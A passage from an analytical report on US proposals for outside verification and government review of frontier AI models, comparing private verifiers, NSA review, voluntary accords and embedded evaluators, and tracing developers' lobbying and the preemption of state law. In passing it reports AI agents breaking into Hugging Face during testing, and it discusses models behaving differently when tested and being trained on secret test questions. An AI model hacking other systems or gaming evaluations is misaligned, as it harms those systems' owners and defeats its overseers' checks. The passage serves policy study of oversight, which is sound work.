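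A crash test also has a defined end, when engineers measure the forces on the dummy and compare them with fixed limits. Hadfield acknowledges in the same article that nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough to call it safe, and she wants IVOs partly so that somebody will develop the missing tests. That is a reasonable argument for funding verifiers, but it means the first IVOs would be developing the tests while also using them to judge models.

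A crash test also has no equivalent of an attacker searching for the weakest part of a model's safeguards. A car can't make its structure stronger during a test, but software can change how a product performs when it is being tested. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests.

Even for cars, crash tests are not enough once software does the driving. Axios' *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (2018) noted that America's five-star crash ratings assess a vehicle's hardware, and that no jurisdiction at the time required an independent test of self-driving software. In 2020, countries working through the United Nations agreed rules for cars that can steer themselves in a motorway lane. Approval authorities must examine how the manufacturer manages safety during design and use, and test the car on a track and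 on public roads. These rules are a much closer precedent for an IVO than a crash test is, although they cover only one task on one kind of road.

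## Government review and voluntary evaluation as alternatives

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law leave private organisations to check AI developers. Some members of Congress want a government agency to examine the most dangerous models before release. The Trump administration has preferred to ask companies to cooperate.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would assign the review of AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have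 to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

A review would last 30 days, and the agency could extend it once by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

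Suppose a developer called Marlow Systems hands over a new model on 1 March. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April with the extension. On 20 April, it recommends that Marlow block requests about attacking one type of power-station controller. Marlow can't release the model until it blocks those requests. If an IVO had made the same recommendation under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Marlow could apparently have refused.

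If the NSA doesn't finish its review in time, the bill lets the developer release the model. Marlow could release its model on 1 May even if the reviewers had found something alarming on 29 April and were still investigating it. Without this rule, the government could block a model indefinitely by never completing the review, and the developer would have no decision to challenge. But the rule also means that an unsafe model could be released because the agency was too busy to finish reviewing it.

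That workload could vary a lot. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would do 20 reviews, with one or two under way at any time. If each developer made a substantial modification every month, the agency would do 60 reviews a year, with about five under way at once, or ten if all needed the extension. An overworked agency might issue a long list of precautions on the last day to avoid losing its say. A developer might also benefit from answering questions slowly, so the Commerce Department would be wise to pause the review period while the NSA waits for an answer.

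More fundamentally, a review before release can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while the company was still testing them. Unless the regulations treated internal testing as deployment, the NSA might not have seen the model by then. The FRONTIER Act's approach has an advantage here because an IVO's assessment would cover internal use.

Dangers can also emerge after release. Three researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* wrote that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks". One of them urged Congress to combine early checks with a system for reporting harm, as regulators do with medicines. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) would have had the Department of Energy review advanced models, but it had no standing system for reporting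 incidents.

Senator Mark Warner's proposal for testing before public release defines a frontier model by its ability, now or after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). A small model trained with little computation would therefore qualify if it were unusually good at designing pathogens. The drawback is that someone must first test a model's capabilities to determine whether the testing requirement applies to it.

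### Whether private testers could do the same work

Gottheimer argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

The argument about clearances is convincing for some threats. In the power-station example, a private tester might not be able to tell whether the model's attack plan would work, and could hardly try it on a real station. The NSA might know from classified work that the weakness the plan relies on exists and that a foreign government has already exploited it. Its reviewers could then judge how much the model would add to what attackers already have.

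Clearances matter less for the rest of a verifier's job. A verifier doesn't need classified information to discover that Marlow counted refusals as wrong answers or skipped a retest that its safety plan required. The government could also clear some private testers, as it clears employees of defence contractors, although the background checks can take months.

The argument about capacity is harder to assess. Private evaluators are scarce, and the NSA is many times larger than any of them, but its staffing is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of its people could evaluate a frontier model. It specializes in communications and computers, and would probably have to borrow biologists to judge whether a model could help somebody grow a pathogen. The Department of Energy has an advantage because its laboratories already have powerful computers and do national security research.

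### The June 2026 executive order

The government already has a voluntary version of this review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could:

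- ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of services such as banks and hospitals.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

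The order covers fewer dangers than Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. A model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

Participation is voluntary, and nobody can penalise a developer for staying out. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) puts more weight on what the order creates, describing the classified tests and the review window as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Both views are reasonable. The order gives the NSA practice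 and a set of tests that Congress could later make compulsory, but until then a company that wants to release a model quickly can ignore them.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clarify the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the rules, which annoyed smaller laboratories. The test questions should be kept secret with good reason, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because a small company needs to understand it before taking part.

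### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord is a page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

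- monitoring its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and making sure that they don't hack into other systems;
- giving an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems;
- working with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- appointing an independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

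The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Since the company decides what it intends, this is close to a compliance audit. An auditor could confirm that Marlow's 60% threshold on its biology test worked as planned without considering whether 60% was sensible.

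The accord also leaves most of the arrangements to the companies. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and the signatories will develop standards among themselves. The audit clause doesn't specify how often the auditor must report, what it may see, or whether the public will learn the results, all of which Illinois law settles at least in part.

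No court or agency can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Within each company, only the board committee can enforce it, and the company chooses that committee's members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that falsely told customers or investors it had passed an audit could still face a claim under ordinary laws against deception. A company that never hired an auditor would face less legal risk. The audit clause sets no deadline, so no signatory could have missed one by December.

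The accord could still have some effect. A director who learns of a serious weakness from an outside auditor will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The signatories also acknowledged in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and legislators can cite that line if a signatory later calls external audits unworkable. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name its members or explain its powers.

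### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more specific promise. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would do so on its own and provide desks, access badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI.

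An embedded evaluator could notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. If Marlow's staff ran a biology test, disliked the result and deleted it, an evaluator with a company laptop might see the test while it was running. The evaluator could also hear over lunch that the team was rushing to meet a launch date. But someone who spends every day with a company's staff may start to share their assumptions, and friendship can make a harsh report harder to write. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile.

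By October Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to carry out the pledge. It had promised METR access and arranged for Faculty's staff to work inside the company, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI also dismissed METR's main technical contact, which made its pledge look less secure, whatever the reason.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce these pledges, except perhaps an evaluator with a signed contract, and that evaluator would probably be reluctant to sue the company that provides its access. Its most practical response to a broken pledge would be to quit and publicly explain why, if its confidentiality agreement allowed that.

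California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warned that companies might use tests to reassure the public without sincerely looking for problems. She told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to consider whether companies building the most powerful systems should be required to accept embedded evaluators, and whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit. The group's deadline was November 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether its recommendations were published.

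Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will inherit whatever the group recommends. The Government Operations Agency could use advice on audit standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, which are due by January 2028. But making embedded evaluators compulsory would probably take a new statute, because California's existing law on IVOs doesn't require developers to hire one.

### How the approaches compare

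| | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | NSA review under the American AI Security Act | Voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical and organisational; limited on classified threats | Strong on cyberattacks and classified threats; would probably need outside help with biology | Depends on whom the company invites |
| Speed | Regular reports every six months, which may come after a release | 30 to 60 days, before release | Can start immediately; embedded evaluators can watch continuously |
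| Secrecy | The public gets a summary and a redacted report | The most sensitive findings would be classified | The company mostly decides what to publish |
| Independence | Licence requires independence from the industry, but the developer chooses and pays | No commercial ties to the developer; open to political pressure | The developer chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement |
| Power to stop a release | None directly; the IVO must refer imminent risks to the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, unless the agency misses its deadline | None |

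The NSA doesn't depend on developers for fees or goodwill, but it isn't neutral. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it could have its own uses for a model that finds unknown software flaws. It might want to delay a public release until it had exploited some of those flaws, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from a delay for safety. A President could also press the agency to be strict with one company and lenient with another. Private verifiers are less exposed to this pressure, although the FRONTIER Act would give a political appointee control over their licences.

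The best argument for government review is that a government could have the power to stop a release. A private organisation shouldn't have that power without an official's approval, and a voluntary arrangement can't stop a company that refuses. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Embedded evaluators have the advantage of speed because they don't have to wait for a model to be ready for release. Expertise is more evenly balanced, since the NSA knows more about certain threats and a good private verifier could learn more about how a company works.

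### What could be combined

Much of an IVO's work would complement the NSA's. The IVO could assess a company throughout the year, including its internal use of models, and the NSA could examine each new model for threats that require classified knowledge to evaluate. The NSA would have the IVO's latest report by the first day of its review, so it wouldn't need the first two weeks to learn how the company tests its models. It could repeat a few of the IVO's tests to check them and use the rest of its 30 days on questions that only it could answer.

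An IVO could get its access by embedding staff at the developer. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to information on request, but an assessor has to know that a record exists before asking for it. An IVO with two or three people inside Marlow would hear about new models and changes to safeguards as they happened. The people writing the six-monthly report could work elsewhere, which would give the IVO some protection against becoming too close to its client.

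The accord also overlaps with state law. Illinois will require auditors to assess a company's internal controls, so from 2028 that audit could cover most of what a signatory promised the White House. This would save money and replace a moral obligation with a legal one. The audit wouldn't cover a signatory outside the Illinois law, such as a chip-maker that had never trained a frontier model.

Combining the two federal bills would take some redrafting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the executive branch could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, while the American AI Security Act would let the NSA delay a release based on its own recommendations. A developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act barred the NSA from using this power when the danger was imminent, which is when the power would matter most. The June executive order would not prevent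 Congress from combining the bills, because a statute can require what a President has declined to require.

Secrecy would be harder to reconcile, because outsiders could read a redacted copy of an IVO's report, but the NSA could not reveal which attacks a model had helped it plan. The agency could safely publish the date each review ended and whether the developer had adopted its recommendations. Customers could then at least tell whether a company had released a model because the NSA had finished its review or because the deadline had passed.

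## How developers and their trade associations have reacted

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Less than two years later it endorsed Illinois SB 315, which also requires them. Anthropic's position has changed more. It first asked California not to enforce safety rules before anyone was harmed, and later called for mandatory testing before release. The other large developers have said much less in public.

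A company may support a bill's aim but want the text changed, or like one clause but dislike the rest. The table lists these positions separately.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | California SB 813 (2025–26) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, 21 August | Endorsed | None found | Backed the outside assessments in September, not the whole bill |
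| Anthropic | Asked for amendments in July; cautiously favourable on 21 August | Endorsed | None found | None found; published its own proposal in June |
| Google | Opposed | None found | None found | None found |
| Microsoft | None found | None found | None found | None found on the bill; has floated similar ideas |
| Meta | Opposed | None found | None found | None found |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, said on 26 August that California should probably pass it | None found | None found | None found |

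"None found" doesn't prove that a company stayed silent, because companies also lobby in private and through trade associations.

### OpenAI

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks from AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

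Besides the audit, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. The Illinois law mostly requires a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it and have someone check that it does. OpenAI's public positions are therefore consistent with it having accepted audits all along or having come to accept them after 2024.

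OpenAI has kept asking for federal rules. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had joined an equivalent federal or European arrangement. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework. That same week, Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

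OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for national safety requirements on 9 September. At a meeting with lawmakers in Washington later that month, he backed the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. A spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the entire bill.

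Some later coverage omits that distinction. Broadband Breakfast wrote in November that OpenAI "backs the bipartisan FRONTIER Act". The difference could matter once Congress starts amending the text, because a company that supports only the assessments is free to oppose making an IVO's recommendations binding, for example, or to drop its support if the bill stops displacing state law.

### Anthropic

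Anthropic argued in March 2024 that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement for AI models. It also thought the details would take years of trial and error to work out, because "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". The Assembly privacy committee quotes this passage.

Anthropic was similarly cautious about SB 1047 that summer. In July it said it would support the bill if the legislature amended it so that the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing particular precautions in advance. The legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain of this. The letter didn't endorse the bill, but it was more favourable than OpenAI's letter of the same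 day.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit of whether a developer followed its own plan, with the results going to the state attorney general. The legislature removed this requirement shortly before Anthropic announced its support, so the endorsement is weak evidence of the company's view of compulsory audits at the time. Its support for the Illinois law in 2026 is much clearer evidence.

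By June 2026 Amodei was comparing AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that models above a certain size should have to pass tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wrote that the government should be able to have a release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". This is close to the opposite of Anthropic's July 2024 request that California do less enforcement before any harm occurred.

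Anthropic's detailed proposal, published alongside the essay, is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one important respect. An evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, including whether it disagreed with the main conclusions and whether the developer had redacted too much. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security information but could otherwise write what it liked, including about how the developer had treated it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO no explicit right to publish anything.

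In other respects, Anthropic's proposal is looser than the bill. It would require developers to engage an evaluator "regularly", while the bill requires reports every six months and sets deadlines for replying to them. The proposal also asks the government to explore a licensing system for evaluators, rather than creating one as the bill would. We found no endorsement of the bill by Anthropic, and its support for similar ideas shouldn't be counted as one.

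### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it was then releasing the weights of its most capable models for anyone to download. A developer can't shut down copies running on other people's computers or control how they are modified, so Meta and other supporters of open models argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing weights.

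That argument is weaker against a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but it might be stronger against the FRONTIER Act. An IVO would have to consider the chance that someone would remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, and an emergency order could do little about copies people had already downloaded. No record was found of Meta or any other developer of open models making this argument about the 2026 legislation.

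Unlike most of the industry, Musk gave SB 1047 qualified support. Two years later his company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit is weak evidence of how xAI would react to an IVO, because the Colorado law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and a company could consistently reject that law and accept audits for catastrophic risk.

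Microsoft's position is even less clear. Broadband Breakfast reports that the company has suggested ideas similar to outside evaluation, but gives no details. We found no position from smaller developers of frontier models.

### Trade associations and investors

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress all opposed Illinois SB 315. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights summarises their argument as one about timing, since certified auditors, agreed methods and accepted safety standards didn't yet exist. (The objection is partly right, though stronger against adequacy assessments than against the compliance audits that Illinois requires.)

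Google and Meta have long belonged to both NetChoice and CCIA. The associations' opposition to the Illinois law suggests that the two companies disliked it too, but doesn't prove it, because an association can take a position that some members dislike. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI or Anthropic belonged to any of the three groups when the groups opposed the bill. If either did, it was helping to fund opposition to a law it had publicly endorsed, and its endorsement would deserve less credit unless it had also tried to change the association's position.

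No AI developer appeared among the supporters or opponents of California's SB 813 in the Assembly committee's list of 1 July 2026. The supporters included Fathom, Omidyar Network and several children's and AI safety groups. TechNet opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning it might drop its opposition if the bill were changed.

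TechNet's main complaint was that California's standards would add to a patchwork. It pointed to Connecticut's pilot and to Ohio's HB 628, another proposal for IVOs, and warned that companies could face technically incompatible sets of best practices. This objection would be serious if the standards were compulsory, but it is much weaker against SB 813, which lets a developer ignore all of them.

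The Chamber raised a better point about procedure. The proposed commission would have published safety standards without any clear duty to consult the public first, and companies might have had no way to challenge a standard in court. The legislature later dropped the commission. Whether this satisfied the Chamber is unconfirmed.

In their letter against AB 1405, TechCA and CCIA said that proper auditors should face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and negligence. An association that still held that view would have to object to the immunity that the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, gives IVOs.

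Some associations have been more supportive of federal legislation. According to Hendrix, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft of the Great American AI Act. That draft would have made IVOs compulsory but also displaced state laws on AI development for three years. BSA later criticised California's voluntary scheme as too vague. The obvious explanation is that the federal draft offered protection from state laws, although BSA may also have preferred its more detailed rules.

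CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act on 28 July, Broadband Breakfast reports. It has concentrated on the case for a single national rule. Its chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Only 6.5% of the claimed saving is therefore anything else:

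(600 − 561) / 600 = 0.065

The result depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It also covers state AI laws of every kind. CCIA counted 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but only a handful of state laws deal with catastrophic risk, and those apply to very few companies. The estimate is therefore almost no use for predicting what an audit in Illinois would cost.

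Investors were most visible in the fight over SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill, arguing that it would burden start-ups and open models. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws and for a national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Brockman's donations were personal and don't establish OpenAI's position, but they are a reason not to infer too much from OpenAI's endorsement of a single state law.

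### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

For developers and associations that want one national rule, section 9 is probably the most valuable part of the July text. Under subsection (b), no state or local government could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, or the results of tests for it;
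- letting outsiders assess, audit, certify or verify that work, including by giving them access to models or records;
- reporting safety incidents to a government.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the federal bill would preempt state laws only on the functions it takes over. States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies that merely use AI, protections for children, and control over what their agencies buy.

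Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that failed this year after the White House called it "unfixable", shows which state requirements section 9 would block. The bill would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and section 9 would block both duties. A separate duty to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots would probably survive. The whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, because protecting an employee isn't disclosure by the developer, an audit or an incident report. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the blocked duties as the core of the bill.

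The audit required by Illinois's SB 315 clearly falls within the second area. Whether section 9 would end it depends on what "new" means. If it means created after the federal law, Illinois could argue that its Act dates from July 2026, so it isn't new. A developer would reply that the duty to hire an auditor doesn't begin until January 2028. If "new" means anything beyond what federal law already requires, Illinois might keep an audit that duplicates the federal one but lose any parts that go beyond it, such as the check on whether a plan covers every required topic.

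A court would more likely conclude that Congress meant to displace the whole audit. The bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws. The sponsors' summary also named the Illinois Act as an example. According to Saxena, Trahan's office has said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

The transition could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Section 9 has no starting date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, California could no longer make developers publish safety plans, and the federal duty to publish one wouldn't begin until 1 July 2028. Illinois would lose an audit requirement due to start in January 2028, and developers wouldn't have to retain a federal auditor until six months later.

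Some companies would never be audited. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit. The federal bill wouldn't, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, but section 9 of the bill would stop Illinois from requiring one. Congress could fix both problems by letting a state duty continue until a federal duty of the same kind applies to the same company.

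California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would mostly survive the July text, because they place duties on auditors and a state agency, while section 9 protects developers. But the legislature couldn't build on them. For example, if Newsom's expert group recommended compulsory embedded evaluators for the largest developers, the July text would prevent California from enacting that requirement for catastrophic risk.

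California and Illinois could still refuse to buy AI systems from developers that had no outside audit, because Section 9 lets states set requirements for the systems they buy. This would be weaker than a legal duty, since a developer could decline the contract, but it would give California's designated IVOs some customers.

Trahan's November outline replaces this clause with "floor preemption", which would preempt only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Which law is more protective might depend on whether they are compared duty by duty or as a whole. The Illinois audit covers more than the audit in section 4(c) of the federal bill, so it would survive a comparison of the two audits. But the federal scheme as a whole has daily fines, emergency orders and IVOs, so a developer could argue that Illinois's law as a whole is less protective and should be preempted. To rule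 out that argument, the final text would need to say that the comparison is made duty by duty.

Opponents of preemption have often attacked the version in the June draft, which covered more state laws than the July bill but expired after three years. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it. Utah's Doug Fiefia, who signed the letter, repeated the objection on 1 December and attributed the three-year provision to the "Frontier AI Act", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date, so on this point the bill is worse for the states than he suggested.

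The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, told Gizmodo that Obernolte and Trahan's legislation "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This accurately describes the July version of section 9, because a state couldn't demand a stricter audit for catastrophic risk. The group also claims that the legislation trades away child safety and consumer protection laws. That doesn't describe the July version well, since it expressly protects child safety laws and leaves most consumer protection laws alone.

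For now, every state law remains in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a President nor an agency can cancel a state law this way, and an order to government lawyers indeed doesn't cancel one. Only a statute such as the FRONTIER Act would give developers the certainty they want.

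### Why a developer might want to be audited

Four explanations are common for why a company would support a bill, and the dates and texts already give some basis for judging each. They can all be true at once, since a company can have several reasons.

A preference for one national rule explains much of OpenAI's record, because the company has asked for federal rules since 2024. It also fits BSA's support for a draft that would displace state laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is whether companies face a harmonised national approach.

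A desire for uniform rules doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, which made state rules less uniform by adding an audit that California and New York don't require. A company could still regard each similar state law as a step towards a national standard. Much of the Illinois Act copies California's, so one safety plan can satisfy most of both, and it accepts compliance with an equally strict federal law as a substitute. But the explanation then becomes hard to refute, because it fits both support for state laws and opposition to them.

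People who call for national rules aren't necessarily trying to escape state ones. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the two California audit laws, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), and he presumably wasn't trying to help developers avoid the laws he was signing. In their June article for Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan said that a national standard would protect people in every state and give businesses clarity.

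**Public trust after the incidents of July 2026.** Freedman and Hadfield argued in Fortune that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. A company in that position has good reason to want an outsider to vouch for it, because its own assurances are less credible than before.

The incidents cannot have prompted the companies' initial support, because OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois bill, and Anthropic had published its federal proposal, before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents could still explain why OpenAI went further in September and backed a federal requirement. They occurred between its June blueprint and Lehane's announcement, but the FRONTIER Act was also introduced in that period and gave OpenAI a specific provision to support.

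**Legal protection** is the weakest of the four. The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers IVOs but not developers. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer for negligence. The Illinois Act creates new penalties for developers and gives them no legal protection. Developers who mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would have had good reason to support the March 2025 version of SB 813, which would have given certified developers a nearly complete defence. No developer was found supporting it, and TechNet opposed it.

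A modest version is more believable, since a favourable report could still help a company in front of a jury. But the company could get that benefit from a voluntary audit, so this doesn't explain why it would want audits to be compulsory.

The most cynical explanation is that developers want an advantage over smaller rivals. In its simplest form, this doesn't fit the bills, because start-ups fall below the audit thresholds. A shortage of verifiers could still hold back a growing company, but Anthropic's proposal would use public money and other help to create more evaluators, which a company trying to keep newcomers out would have little reason to suggest.

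Schruers warns that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most. That is plausible for laws on chatbots or age checks, but it hardly applies to SB 315, which exempts anyone with annual revenue of $500 million or less.

An advantage over *large* rivals is more plausible. Suppose the hypothetical Marlow Systems already delays each release by three weeks for outside testing, and a competitor of the same size doesn't. Marlow loses three weeks of sales every time. If the law makes both companies wait, Marlow can keep testing without that disadvantage. Its motive for supporting the law would be commercial, but it would benefit because the law made a careless competitor more careful, which is the law's purpose. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which wants AI development to slow down, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government steps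 in. A developer that privately agreed with him would also want a law that applied to its rivals.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What a company with this motive would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One national rule | Withdraw support if stricter state laws survive | Support Trahan's revised bill with its federal floor |
| Public trust | Ask for verifiers that it doesn't choose, and let them publish | Support audits but resist publication or independent selection |
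| Legal protection | Ask for a presumption of reasonable care, or a cap on damages | Support audits while opposing any such clause |
| Advantage over smaller rivals | Press for lower thresholds, or oppose licensing more verifiers | Support exemptions for newcomers and money for new verifiers |
| Pressure on large rivals | Insist that every large developer is covered, with real penalties | Accept a duty that competitors can easily avoid |

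The first row offers the best opportunity to test a developer's motives. The revised bill that Lau and colleagues describe may come back in January with the same assessments but much weaker preemption of state law. If OpenAI still backs the assessments then, avoiding state law can't be its main reason. If it withdraws its support, the case for that explanation will be much stronger, although OpenAI might also object to the new rules on recursive self-improvement. It would help if legislators asked the company about each change separately.

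Private requests for amendments would be more revealing than endorsements, because a company risks little by endorsing a bill that is going to pass anyway. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and roughly what it spent, but not which side it took or what wording it wanted. Committees could publish the amendments companies send them, as the Assembly committee did in part when it quoted the Chamber's letter. Associations could also disclose which members supported a position. Without these disclosures, Google and Meta can leave public opposition to others, and outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from the two companies.
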